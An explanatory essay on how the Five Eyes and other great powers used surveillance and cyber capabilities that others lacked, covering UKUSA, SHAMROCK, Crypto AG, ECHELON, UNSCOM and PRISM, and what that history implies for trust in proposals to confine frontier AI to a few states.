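# How great powers have used surveillance and cyber capabilities that others lacked, without outside checks

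## What counts as an exclusive capability and as an outside check

Since 1945 a few governments have been able to intercept messages, and later to break into computers, in ways that most other states could neither match nor reliably detect. The United States has held many of these capabilities, often jointly with its partners in the Five Eyes, its intelligence alliance with the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. China and Russia have held others. How all these governments used their capabilities is relevant to a dispute about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some proposals would leave frontier AI with a small group of states and keep everyone else from developing or obtaining it. States outside the group would have to trust those inside it, and they can judge whether to do so partly by the likely members' past conduct.

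In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips among trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access. Ryan (2026) replied in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that such a coalition would struggle to see the risks beyond its borders, and that states expected to follow the rules need some part in shaping them. An excluded state, in turn, cannot see what the members do with their systems.

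Some plans to restrict AI would not reserve the restricted capability for their members. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would accept limits on their own AI training and research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, which wrote the proposal, argues that control of advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access would make the agreement effective before every state had joined. Outsiders would still have to trust that member countries had no secret state-backed projects, which the proposal lists among the ways it could fail.

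Governments already face a version of this question when they buy technology. According to Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, mistrust of American data governance affects which AI and cloud services middle powers buy. Even allies worry about the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the US to provide data they store at home or abroad. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* considers an American offer of assured access to frontier AI in exchange for safety and security commitments, and lists trust in American assurances as a major obstacle.

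### Degrees of exclusivity

An exclusive capability is a means of surveillance or cyberattack that one state or a small group holds and that most others can neither match nor reliably detect. American officials call this "Nobody But Us", or NOBUS. Buchanan's 2017 Hoover Institution essay *Nobody But Us* traces the idea to a conflict between two jobs of the National Security Agency (NSA). The agency gathers signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and it also protects American communications from interception. In the Second World War these jobs did not conflict, because Germany and the United States used different cipher machines. Now Americans and their adversaries use the same operating systems and phones, so a flaw that lets the NSA in may also let others in. The NOBUS approach is to close every way in except those that only the United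 States can use.

Someone has to decide which routes those are. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a weakness that takes "four acres of Cray [super]computers" to exploit, and thought the agency had no ethical or legal duty to get such a weakness fixed. But the decision rests on a guess about rivals who hide their own abilities, a difficulty Buchanan himself raises. Exclusivity is therefore an estimate that can become outdated. A capability can have one holder, a few or many, and this can change without the first holder noticing.

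Only a few countries can tap the fibre-optic cables that carry much of the world's internet traffic, because doing so depends on geography. Most of the high-capacity transatlantic cables run through Britain, and most traffic from one South American country to another goes through Miami. A leaked NSA estimate once put the share of the world's internet traffic that crossed the United States at about 90 per cent. Access to these routes makes bulk collection possible, which means gathering communications or records in quantity without first naming a target.

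Other states can tap the traffic that crosses their own territory. *Characterizing and Avoiding Routing Detours Through Surveillance States* (2016) lists France, Germany, Russia and Kazakhstan among the countries that conduct network surveillance. Much foreign traffic also passes within their reach. In one of its two samples, *Measuring Irregular Geographic Exposure on the Internet* (2019) found that 44 per cent of internet paths ran physically through at least one country they would not be expected to cross, given the geography. The Five Eyes differ from these states in how much of everyone's traffic they can reach. Buchanan found no evidence that Russian or Chinese telecommunications companies had secretly collected data in bulk from Five Eyes networks, though he acknowledged that nobody could be sure.

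Satellite interception has spread much further. In *Don't Look Up*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) report scanning satellite traffic on a wide scale from one site in California with consumer hardware, which researchers had assumed would take a state's equipment. They put the price of an interception station at US$600. They scanned 411 transponders, the relays aboard a satellite, on 39 satellites. Half of the links carried unencrypted internet traffic, and the intercepted traffic included phone calls, text messages and tracking data for military assets. Intelligence agencies can still intercept more broadly. The team could receive only one direction of each exchange, and only from satellites in view of its dish. Specialist firms sell governments survey systems at much higher prices, and one vendor says its system can break some of the encryption.

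Zero-days are harder to classify. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not know about and for which no fix exists. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* discusses a 2017 RAND study in which exploits, the code that takes advantage of such flaws, lasted 6.9 years on average. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that, in the same study, outsiders had found about 5.7 per cent of a given stockpile after a year. Those figures suggest that one agency can have sole knowledge of a flaw for years, but the collection was small, and the study tracked when flaws became public. It would have missed a rival agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet about it. Brown, an exploit dealer whom Motherboard interviewed, thought the average life was closer to one year.

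Zero-days as a class are no longer exclusive to a few states, because a government that cannot find flaws itself can now buy the use of them. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the year, counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025. For the first time, it attributed more of these to commercial surveillance vendors, the companies that sell spyware, than to traditional state espionage groups. It linked another nine to financially motivated groups.

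### Three layers of control

An outside check is a limit enforced by someone other than the executive branch of the government that has the capability. The enforcer may be a legislature or court at home, a foreign state or court, a treaty body, or a company.

The executive's own rules do not count as an outside check, because the executive writes them, decides whether it has kept them, and can change them in secret. Hayden's test is one such rule. The Obama White House stated another, that the United States would generally try to report flaws in American software to the makers. Internal rules can benefit foreigners, since fixing a flaw protects everyone who uses the program. But outsiders struggle to judge how the executive applies them. The NSA reportedly used one Windows flaw for five years before Microsoft learned of it, and Buchanan observes that this choice is hard to evaluate without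 knowing what intelligence the flaw produced.

Domestic courts and legislatures are the next check. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, shows the strength and limits of this check. It lets US agencies compel American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. Once a year the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works largely in secret, approves certifications that set the scope of collection. The agencies then choose their targets without a warrant for each one. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports nearly 350,000 targets a year. Through a programme called PRISM, the NSA obtains emails, messages and images from firms such as Google, Microsoft and Apple. Section 702 collection also picks up messages that Americans send to targets, and the FBI can search the collected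 messages.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, which CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) blamed on inaction in Congress. Collection continues because the court's March 2026 order is valid until March 2027. In November the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include the restoration in the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

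The debate over Section 702 has mostly concerned Americans. Reformers want agents to get a court's approval before searching the collected material for an American's information, citing the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. A bill that passed the House in April 2026 but died in the Senate would have required only an attorney's approval and a written justification for each search, with prison terms for intentional misuse. These proposals would do little for a Brazilian engineer whose email an agency has collected. Her main protection in the statute is the requirement that collection serve a foreign intelligence purpose, and that purpose is also the agency's reason for collecting her email.

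Strong domestic checks can thus protect citizens while leaving foreigners exposed. Courts apply the protections that the law provides. Legislators could extend those protections to foreigners, but they have less reason to because they answer to voters. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* makes the same distinction for AI. Anthropic could obtain an injunction from an American court in its dispute with the US government, but a foreign military that depends on American AI has no such recourse.

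The remaining checks come from foreigners. Another state can retaliate, a foreign court can forbid companies to send data abroad, and a treaty body can inspect if its members let it. A government can also move its data to a domestic cloud provider, where an order to an American provider cannot reach it. Foreign enforcers have the most reason to care about the people under surveillance. But exclusivity weakens their checks the most, because a state that cannot detect a capability has trouble proving its use, let alone stopping it.

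Companies are hard to classify in this scheme because some help with surveillance and others limit it. In its documents, the NSA praised the telecommunications firm AT&T for its "extreme willingness to help". The maker of Signal, a messaging app, designed its service so that only the people in a conversation can read it. When the US government served a secret demand on the firm, it had little to hand over. Such encryption protects Americans and Brazilians equally, unlike a warrant rule that covers only Americans.

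### Cyber espionage, prepositioning and cyberattack

Cyber espionage means entering a computer system to copy information. Prepositioning means gaining and keeping access to a system so that one can disrupt it later. A cyberattack causes disruption, damage or destruction. Theft of data alone counts as cyber espionage, even when the theft is large or journalists call it an attack.

All three can begin with the same break-in. An operator tricks an employee into opening a file, or uses a zero-day, to run code on the target's machine. The code may record keystrokes and the screen, make itself hard to remove, and spread to other computers on the network. The operator can then copy files for years, do nothing, or send a command that wipes the disks. Spying often prepares for sabotage, because sabotaging a power station requires knowing how that station works.

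The victim has trouble telling what an intruder wants. Charrier and colleagues describe groups with links to China that use flaws in routers and security appliances to keep long-term footholds in strategic networks. They class the groups as espionage actors, but the victim cannot tell from a foothold alone how the intruder means to use it. The choice of victim is a better clue, since a water utility has few secrets worth years of access. The intruder's purpose can also change, and a government that entered a network to listen may decide in a crisis to shut it down. No general treaty bans espionage in peacetime, but some rules protect particular targets, such as the embassies, archives and official correspondence covered by the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961.

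### Grades of evidence

An admission by the government responsible is the best evidence. It establishes who acted, but seldom how often or how widely, because the government chooses what to admit.

Official reassurance deserves much less weight than official admission. In March 2026, for example, a government fact sheet credited the FBI with 98.9 per cent compliance in its Section 702 searches for Americans' communications. Eight days earlier the surveillance court had signed an opinion that, according to press reports collected in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, faulted search filters that let analysts reach such communications without the approvals and records the law requires. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critic's account, points out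 that searches nobody logged could escape both the audits and the annual count.

Court records are nearly as strong evidence as admissions. A judge can demand classified papers, and a court's finding can prove that a programme existed and that officials broke a particular rule. But courts rule only on what comes before them, and their opinions may stay secret. By 27 October 2026 the government was 44 days past the legal deadline for releasing the March opinion or a summary of it, so the public still knew its contents only at second hand. An indictment is weaker evidence than a judgment because no trial has tested the prosecutor's accusation.

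A genuine leaked document proves what an agency planned, paid for or told its own staff, but not that the programme worked as well as the agency claimed or that it still runs. Buchanan relies heavily on the files that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, and he could not say whether the 90 per cent estimate for internet traffic still held in 2017. A leaker may also release a few damning pages from a file that records refusals and safeguards elsewhere.

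Forensic reports, in which investigators examine malicious code and the traces it left, can prove that an intrusion happened and what the code was able to do. They are weaker evidence of who did it. Investigators established that someone had altered the encryption code of Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, in 2008 and again in 2012, but the common belief that the NSA was behind the first change rests on motive and leaked files. Forensic reports also cover only the intrusions that someone detected. Charrier and colleagues warn that their count of zero-days in routers and similar devices is probably too low, because most of these devices cannot run the software that would reveal an intruder.

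Attribution is a public claim that a particular state carried out an operation, presented with evidence and a stated level of confidence. A government that makes this claim shows that it is willing to stand behind the accusation. Judging whether the accusation is true requires evidence that the government may keep secret, and the accuser is often a rival of the accused. Agreement among several governments makes the claim more credible if they investigated separately. A joint statement by the Five Eyes counts for less than five independent findings because the members share so much of their intelligence.

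Anonymous officials rank last as sources. They can point to a programme years before any document surfaces, and some have been right. But readers cannot check their motives or access, so a claim that rests on them alone is only a lead until stronger evidence supports it.

Much of what outsiders know about American and British programmes comes from leaks and admissions, while what they know about Chinese and Russian operations comes largely from forensic reports and the accusations of rival governments. Evidence about recent years is thin for all the great powers because of the disclosure lag, the time between the start of a secret programme and its first well-evidenced public exposure. A state with few known cases may have held back, or it may have kept its secrets well.

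## Interception alliances and rigged cipher machines, 1945 to 2001

The Five Eyes alliance grew out of a wartime partnership between American and British codebreakers, who had worked together since 1941. On 12 September 1945 President Truman authorised his secretaries of war and the navy to continue the collaboration, and to "extend, modify or discontinue" it as American interests required. The two countries signed a formal agreement, now known as UKUSA, on 5 March 1946. The NSA left Truman's memorandum out of the papers it published on the alliance in 2010 and released it only after a lawsuit, as Kim and Perlin recount in *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance* (2019).

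### What the UKUSA partners promised each other

The revised text in the NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955) shows how much the partners intended to share. Each side would give the other its results from six kinds of work on foreign communications, including collecting traffic, obtaining cipher equipment, breaking codes and translating messages. An appendix required them to hand over raw intercepts too, "continuously, currently, and without request". A party needed the other's consent to exclude any of this. It could withhold a method or technique on its own authority, but it then had to describe it well enough to convey its significance.

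"Foreign communications" included the messages of governments and armies, and also those of a foreign country's private citizens if they might contain useful information. The draft of November 1945, in the NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), specified information of military, political or economic value. Neither partner could pass intercepts to anyone who would exploit them commercially unless the other had agreed.

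The agencies divided their work by consultation rather than by treaty. An appendix in force from January 1955 called a one-sided allocation of major tasks "undesirable and impracticable" as a main principle. Under it, they would send each other proposals for cutting duplication and would normally keep exchanging raw traffic, whichever agency took on a task. The arrangement was looser still by 1985, when an NSA review, which Kim and Perlin summarise, found that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, settled much of the division through personal contact, with nothing formal on paper. GCHQ also had direct access to NSA computer systems. An NSA memorandum of 1993 proposed listing what the agency withheld from Britain, because listing everything it shared would take too many working hours.

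This pooling made the capability more exclusive, because an outsider who wanted to match the alliance would have needed several countries' territory and staff as well as American money. Caspar Weinberger, a former US defence secretary, said that the United States had neither the opportunity nor the resources to collect all the intelligence it needed alone. According to a 1997 briefing paper for President Clinton, some part of GCHQ, redacted in the document, existed "solely to satisfy NSA tasking".

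Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to the NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). They had less say than the founders. All three gave formal assurances that they would follow the rules on secrecy and dealings with outsiders, and the directors of the NSA and GCHQ decided which technical material was relevant to their work. Secrecy also weakened control within New Zealand's government, because ministers could not restrain a programme they did not know about. David Lange, a former prime minister, said he learned from a book that his country had committed itself to an integrated electronic network, and called it "an outrage" that he and other ministers "were told so little".

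The main text of the UKUSA agreement contains no promise by the partners not to spy on one another, though journalists often describe it that way, as AP's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* does. The text defines a foreign country as any country other than the United States and the Commonwealth members, which puts the partners' own messages outside the exchange but does not forbid anyone to intercept them. The promise seems to have come later and informally. *Collection, Processing and Dissemination of Allied Communications* (2013), a draft NSA directive that leaked that year, says the agreement had "evolved" to include a common understanding that neither government would target the other's citizens, though each reserved the right to do so when its own interests required. The draft let a senior NSA official approve such targeting without telling the partner. *United States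 Can Spy on Britons Despite Pact, N.S.A. Memo Says* reported that the agency would not say whether the draft had become policy or whether it had ever spied on Britain without consent.

### SHAMROCK, MINARET and the act of 1978

UKUSA's definition of foreign communications also left out messages between Americans. American law was supposed to protect those messages, but for thirty years it protected them poorly. During the war, telegraph companies had given military intelligence copies of foreign traffic under the censorship rules. When the war ended, the Army Security Agency asked them to continue, and RCA Global, ITT World Communications and Western Union International did. The NSA, which Truman created in 1952, took over the programme under the name SHAMROCK.

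Snider's *Unlucky SHAMROCK* gives the fullest inside account. He was a Senate investigator in 1975 when Louis Tordella, the NSA's retired deputy director, explained the programme to him. In the 1950s a courier collected reels of used paper tape each day, with the telegrams punched into them as holes. In the early 1960s the telegraph companies switched to magnetic tape, which they wanted to keep, so the NSA needed somewhere to make copies. The CIA rented it an office in New York from 1966 until 1973, when CIA lawyers became worried and the agency withdrew. The NSA then found its own space in Manhattan. Computers at NSA headquarters searched the copies for messages of intelligence interest, typically those that came from foreign establishments in the United States or looked encrypted.

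Hardly anyone supervised SHAMROCK. One lower-level manager ran it from 1952 until he retired in 1970. He reported to Tordella, who sometimes heard nothing about it for years. Tordella thought the companies had been told that Truman approved. He could not say whether any later president had known, and the only defence secretary he knew had been briefed was James Schlesinger, in 1973. The companies took no payment, and nobody could find a written agreement. Company witnesses told Snider they had assumed the NSA wanted only foreign intelligence, and none knew of their company ever having asked.

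NSA officials disagreed about how much the programme had affected Americans. One briefer told Snider that, in practice, nobody looked at Americans' telegrams. Tordella said that in a few cases the NSA had searched for Americans' international messages by name, and that it would have sorted the SHAMROCK tapes by those names too. Tordella's account deserves more weight because he knew the programme best and was admitting something that embarrassed his former agency.

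The NSA kept such names on a "watch list". *The National Security Agency and Fourth Amendment Rights*, the AARC public archive's introduction to the Senate hearings, says the NSA created the associated project, MINARET, in 1969 to spy on peace groups and black power organisations. The CIA had also asked the NSA to monitor certain Americans in the antiwar movement. The NSA had justified its collection system by its foreign targets, but it could turn the system on domestic dissenters by adding their names to a list.

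A Senate select committee under Frank Church uncovered all this when it investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975. At first Snider and a colleague found nothing. The two Senate committees that funded the NSA each had one cleared staff member, and neither had heard of any abuse. Retired employees complained about parking spaces rather than abuses. The first lead came in May, from two mentions of the NSA in some 800 pages of CIA employees' recollections of past improprieties. The NSA still put off answering until a *New York Times* article in August made part of the story public. The defence secretary had already ended SHAMROCK in May because, according to the NSA briefer, it was producing little of value.

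The committee and the Ford administration next disagreed over publication. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1975) records the first public testimony to Congress by an NSA director, on 29 October 1975. The administration let him discuss the watch list but not SHAMROCK. President Ford telephoned senators, and Attorney General Edward Levi appealed to them in person, objecting especially to naming the companies. Snider had privately recommended withholding the names too, because he believed the companies had acted out of patriotism and might refuse to help in future. Church considered the programme illegal. The committee voted to publish, largely on party lines as Snider recalls. The vote was an outside check in the full sense, because a legislature overruled the executive about the executive's own secrets, but it came thirty years after the collection began and only after CIA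 employees had supplied the lead.

The senators on the Church Committee were mainly concerned with Americans' rights, as the title of its *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) shows. Congress responded to the scandals with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and generally required its approval before agencies wiretapped people inside the United States for foreign intelligence.

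The act protected Americans and, to a lesser degree, foreigners on American soil. The NSA could still intercept foreigners' messages abroad without going to any court, and SHAMROCK's critics had not asked for those messages to be protected. The agency's internal rules had the same priority. The NSA's *United States Signals Intelligence Directive 18* (1993) instructed staff to work in a way that "safeguards the constitutional rights of U.S. persons", a category made up mainly of citizens and permanent residents.

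### Crypto AG

Many foreign governments tried to protect their messages with encryption equipment from Crypto AG, a Swiss firm founded by the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, signed a secret agreement on the company in Munich and then ran it together, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). Over the decades the firm supplied some 120 countries. Daily Sabah (2020) lists Iran, India, Pakistan and South American governments among the buyers, none of whom knew who owned the firm.

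The scheme worked because a weak cipher looks like a strong one to its users. A typical cipher machine combines each message with a long sequence of characters that appears random, and the recipient's machine, set to the same key, reproduces the sequence to recover the text. The designer can make that sequence easier to predict than it looks. The machines still encrypt and decrypt messages correctly, so customers do not notice the flaw in daily use, but a codebreaker who knows about it can intercept the encrypted text and work out the message. Crypto AG's owners had weaknesses of this general kind built into its products, which let them read the secret messages of governments that had bought the machines.

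Sales earned the two services millions of dollars. The CIA boasted in its internal history, quoted by The Daily Beast, that customers were in effect paying two other states, and perhaps up to six, to read their secrets. The victims included allies. The Diplomat's *What the Tale of Crypto AG Reveals About the Nature of US* (2020) points out that the Soviet Union and China did not buy the machines and used their own cryptography. Crypto AG therefore gave its owners the least access to their main rivals and the most to states that had chosen to rely on a neutral supplier.

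The BND withdrew in the early 1990s because it feared exposure. No court or parliament had told it to stop. The CIA carried on alone until it sold the company's assets in 2018.

The *Baltimore Sun* had reported on the firm earlier, but proof came in February 2020, when *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) described the operation as part of a joint investigation with German and Swiss broadcasters. Miller had obtained the CIA's history of the operation, and the German broadcaster ZDF had a similar account from the BND, according to NPR. Because the two partner agencies had recorded much the same story for their own staff, the joint ownership and the rigging are about as certain as leaked documents can make them. The agencies' claims of success call for more caution. The Swiss government ordered an inquiry after the story broke (The Guardian, 2020), half a century too late for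 the firm's customers.

### ECHELON

The Five Eyes' interception network came under public suspicion much sooner. In 1988 the British journalist Duncan Campbell wrote in the *New Statesman* about a global system called ECHELON. In July 2000 the European Parliament set up a temporary committee to verify that the system existed and find out whether it endangered European industry. The committee could not compel American officials to testify or open their files. According to Telepolis' *Echelon hopelessly overestimated*, Gerhard Schmid, the German member who drafted the committee's report, said during the inquiry that he had no hard proof of the system's existence or of American spying on European business.

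Schmid (2001), in *Report on the existence of a global system for the interception*, nevertheless concluded that the five UKUSA countries ran a worldwide interception system. The committee had no formal proof, but so many statements agreed, including some from American sources, that it considered the system's existence "no longer in doubt", in the words of the European Parliament's *Echelon interception system*. The inference was reasonable. The UKUSA text, which the British and American governments published in 2010, confirms the five-country partnership, though it does not describe ECHELON.

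European critics claimed that the United States used ECHELON to steal business from European firms. Agence Europe (2001) reported that the committee found no concrete proof of economic espionage. The committee had good grounds to believe that companies' messages were intercepted, but none it could document that they were given to competitors. This does not clear the Five Eyes, because the best evidence was in files the committee had no power to see.

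On 5 September 2001 the Parliament adopted a resolution on the report by 367 votes to 154, with 34 abstentions. The resolution, as the European Parliament's *Echelon interception system* (2001) records, called on member states to give all European citizens the same guarantees of privacy. Some of these governments were poorly placed to protect privacy. Britain was a founder of UKUSA, and Germany's intelligence service had owned half of the Crypto AG partnership until a few years before.

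### Eavesdropping through UN weapons inspectors

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) was responsible for finding and dismantling Iraq's forbidden weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. To learn how Iraq was hiding them, its inspectors carried commercial radio equipment in 1996 and 1997 that picked up the coded communications of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States interpreted the recordings, according to Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*. In 1998 an American device took over the collection from the inspectors. It sent the intercepts by satellite to the NSA, which chose some to pass back to UNSCOM, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account that The Irish Times summarises in *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges*.

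UNSCOM received nothing from a separate interception operation. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to relay pictures from the commission's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. Antennas they hid in it intercepted microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units, as Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* explains. Gellman (1999), citing documents and unnamed US government employees, reported in the *Washington Post* that the interception went on for three years without the commission's knowledge.

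American officials made their admissions in stages. On 6 January 1999 the *Post* reported that Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, had what he considered convincing evidence that inspectors had helped to collect intelligence for American efforts to undermine the Iraqi regime (Gellman 1999). That day officials conceded that the United States had received intelligence from the inspectors, but called it a by-product of their mission and denied any joint eavesdropping aimed at overthrowing Saddam (Lippman and Goshko 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). The administration later confirmed the radio interception and said that it had acted only in cooperation with UNSCOM. When the story of the hidden antennas appeared in March, a White House spokesman said that everything the United States had done was to support the commission, but would not discuss whether it had acted without the commission's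 knowledge (CBS News, *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*). Officials therefore confirmed the radio operation, but the evidence for the microwave operation is the *Post*'s reporting, which the government did not deny outright.

The inspectors had already left Iraq by the time of the disclosures. They left in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, after years of Iraqi obstruction. But the spying made their return harder. Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of working for foreign intelligence, and one of its ambassadors now said the reports proved its grievances justified. Arms Control Today judged that the commission's credibility "may have been fatally undermined". The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new inspectorate at the end of 1999. Inspections were one of the few foreign checks with real access to a secretive state, and the United States had used that access to collect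 intelligence for itself.

### Confidence in the checks by 2001

Americans had some reason in 2001 to think their own checks worked. Congress had exposed the abuses of the Cold War, the NSA now needed a court's approval for wiretaps at home, and Snider, writing around the turn of the century, described congressional oversight as "highly intrusive". Foreigners had much less to rely on. The European Parliament had pieced together the outline of a secret system but could do little about it. Most governments also did not know what there was to check. Britain did not officially acknowledge UKUSA until 2006, and Crypto AG was still operating under CIA ownership.

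The attacks of 11 September 2001 came six days after the Parliament's vote. On 4 October President Bush authorised the NSA to monitor international calls and emails of people inside the United States without warrants, bypassing the court Congress had created in 1978 to approve such surveillance. *Bush Lets U.S. Spy on Callers Without Courts* (Risen and Lichtblau, 2005) revealed the programme to the public but dated the order to 2002. The government declassified the October 2001 date in 2013.

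## Five Eyes spying on allied leaders, companies and international organisations, 2001 to 2013

Bush's order of October 2001 was meant to find Al Qaeda cells inside the United States. Under the resulting programme, code-named Stellar Wind, the NSA also gathered Americans' call records in bulk. It sent the FBI so many useless leads that agents called them "Pizza Hut cases", after suspicious calls that turned out to be takeaway orders. In *Afterword*, a study of the NSA under Bush and Barack Obama, Hammond and Aldrich stress that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and the campaign against terrorism took priority at the agency, and that diplomatic targets often came "a poor third". The NSA and GCHQ still kept spying on friendly governments throughout these years. Most of the evidence comes from the files that Snowden gave to journalists in 2013.

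### How the agencies collected messages

To obtain messages through PRISM, the US government served an American company with a directive, a binding order to help. It also gave the company selectors, which were the email addresses or other identifiers of the people it wanted to watch. The company then handed over the matching communications. Secrecy made it hard for companies to explain their part. In 2013 Yahoo, which was being sued over its reported role in PRISM, asked the surveillance court to release the directives and briefs from an earlier case.

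PRISM could collect only data that American firms held. The NSA used upstream collection for messages in transit. Telecommunications companies gave it access to traffic on cables inside the United States, and filters picked out the messages that contained a selector. GCHQ's Tempora programme, which the Guardian revealed in June 2013, copied traffic from cables that landed in Britain into a temporary store, and analysts searched the store afterwards. This let them look back over the last few days' messages of someone nobody had been watching when the messages were sent.

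In October 2013 the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA and GCHQ were also copying data from the private links between Google's data centres, and between Yahoo's. Both companies already had to comply with directives under PRISM. But the agencies tapped the links outside the United States, where the NSA did not need the surveillance court's approval. The approval requirement therefore did little to protect users whose email the companies had copied to data centres abroad.

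The NSA also collected the phone records of nearly all Americans, under orders the surveillance court had granted since 2006. The Los Angeles Times' *FISA court defends NSA surveillance decisions* (2013) describes the records as dialling data, without the callers' names or anything they said. Analysts could start from a suspect's number and trace the people he had called, then the people they had called. Judge Claire Eagan defended the programme in an opinion of August 2013, which the court released after Snowden's leak. The programme covered calls made in the United States rather than the conversations of foreign governments, and it caused much of the American outcry.

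### The certification of 2010

Section 702, the law that governed PRISM and upstream collection, treated the Five Eyes differently from everyone else. In June 2014 the *Washington Post* published one of the yearly certifications that the surveillance court approves under this law, along with supporting papers from Snowden's files. The document, ODNI's *DNI/AG 702(g) Certification 2010-A* (2014), authorised the NSA to collect intelligence about the foreign governments, factions, political organisations and government-controlled entities named in an attached list. The Hill's *NSA received broader authority for overseas intelligence* reports that the list covered 193 countries and left out only the United States and its four partners. The American Civil Liberties Union's *List of Foreign Governments and Organizations Authorized for Surveillance* (2014) describes the 193 entries more precisely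 as "governments, factions, entities, and political organizations". On either description, the list included nearly every government outside the alliance, among them France, Germany, Israel, Russia and Iran. The certification also covered the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the European Union.

A person could become a target without working for any of these bodies. *Affidavit of General Keith B. Alexander*, the NSA director's sworn statement supporting the certification, described the targets as foreigners abroad who had, would receive or were likely to pass on intelligence about a listed power. A journalist or academic who corresponded with a minister could fit that description. Several of the purposes Alexander gave were defensive, such as protection against attack, terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. But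 he also included information relating to "the conduct of the foreign affairs of the United States", which could cover almost any negotiation.

Judge John Bates of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the certification on 19 August 2010, according to Mroczkowski (2015), in *In re DNI/AG [702] Certification 2010-A*, a summary of the case. In his one-page order, *In re DNI/AG Certification 2010-A* (2010), Bates found that the certification contained everything the statute required, and that the procedures for choosing targets and for handling Americans' information were consistent with the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The statute did not require him to decide whether the United States had good reason to spy on Germany or the World Bank.

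The list did not tightly limit the NSA either. The agency could begin to collect intelligence about a foreign power that was not on it if it told the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, both members of the executive, within five business days. The certification does not exempt the four partners by name. Their protection rested on their absence from the list and on the informal understanding that had developed around UKUSA. Denmark and Germany had less protection, and a German minister had the same standing under the certification as a Russian one.

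The government never declassified the papers, and NSA officials would not say whether they were genuine. But the certification, the affidavit and the order match one another in detail and match what the statute requires, which makes them strong evidence that the NSA had this authority. They do not show that the NSA used it against every name on the list.

### Heads of government

An NSA memo of October 2006, which the Guardian published in October 2013, suggests that spying on leaders was routine. SecurityWeek reported that officials at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon passed on foreign politicians' phone numbers, and that one official had supplied 200 numbers, including those of 35 world leaders. According to a passage quoted by Illinois Public Media, most of the numbers were probably public already, but 43 were new to the agency, which began to monitor them and several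 others. Just Security's *News Roundup and Notes* (2013) reports that the memo's author conceded that the surveillance had produced "little reportable intelligence".

*Der Spiegel* reported the same month that the NSA had been intercepting Angela Merkel's mobile phone. Hammond and Aldrich attribute the tapping to the Special Collection Service, a joint field unit of the NSA and the CIA. Merkel told an EU summit that spying between friends was "just not done". Caitlin Hayden, spokeswoman for the US National Security Council, told The Intercept that the United States was "not monitoring and will not monitor" Merkel's communications. She did not deny that it had done so before, and she would not rule out spying on other senior German officials.

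In March 2014 The Intercept and *Der Spiegel* described another NSA file, from Nymrod, a system that searches intelligence reports and transcripts of intercepted calls, faxes and computer traffic for mentions of a target. The file shows 11 heads of state or government from a list of 122, among them Merkel, Bashar al-Assad of Syria and Álvaro Uribe of Colombia. The system had more than 300 references to Merkel alone. That proves the NSA had a good deal of material about her, but a leader could appear in such a list because other people mentioned him on a tapped line. The *Wall Street Journal*, cited by Hammond and Aldrich, gives a better estimate of how many leaders the NSA monitored directly, about 35. The agency abruptly stopped some of its operations after Obama ordered internal reviews.

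### The United Nations, the IAEA, the EU and the G20

The best-documented spying for diplomatic advantage came before the invasion of Iraq. On 31 January 2003 an NSA official, Frank Koza, wrote that the agency was mounting a "surge" against members of the UN Security Council to learn how they planned to vote on a resolution authorising force. He wanted anything that could give American policymakers "an edge in obtaining results favorable to U.S. goals". The Institute for Public Accuracy's *Top Secret Document Reveals U.S. Spying on U.N. Delegates* lists his targets as Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Bulgaria and Guinea, with extra attention to Pakistan. Some press accounts put Mexico in Bulgaria's place. Katharine Gun, who worked at GCHQ, leaked the memo, according to The Nation's *Remember When NSA Surveillance Was Used to Help Launch the Iraq War?* The *Observer* published it that March, before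 any vote.

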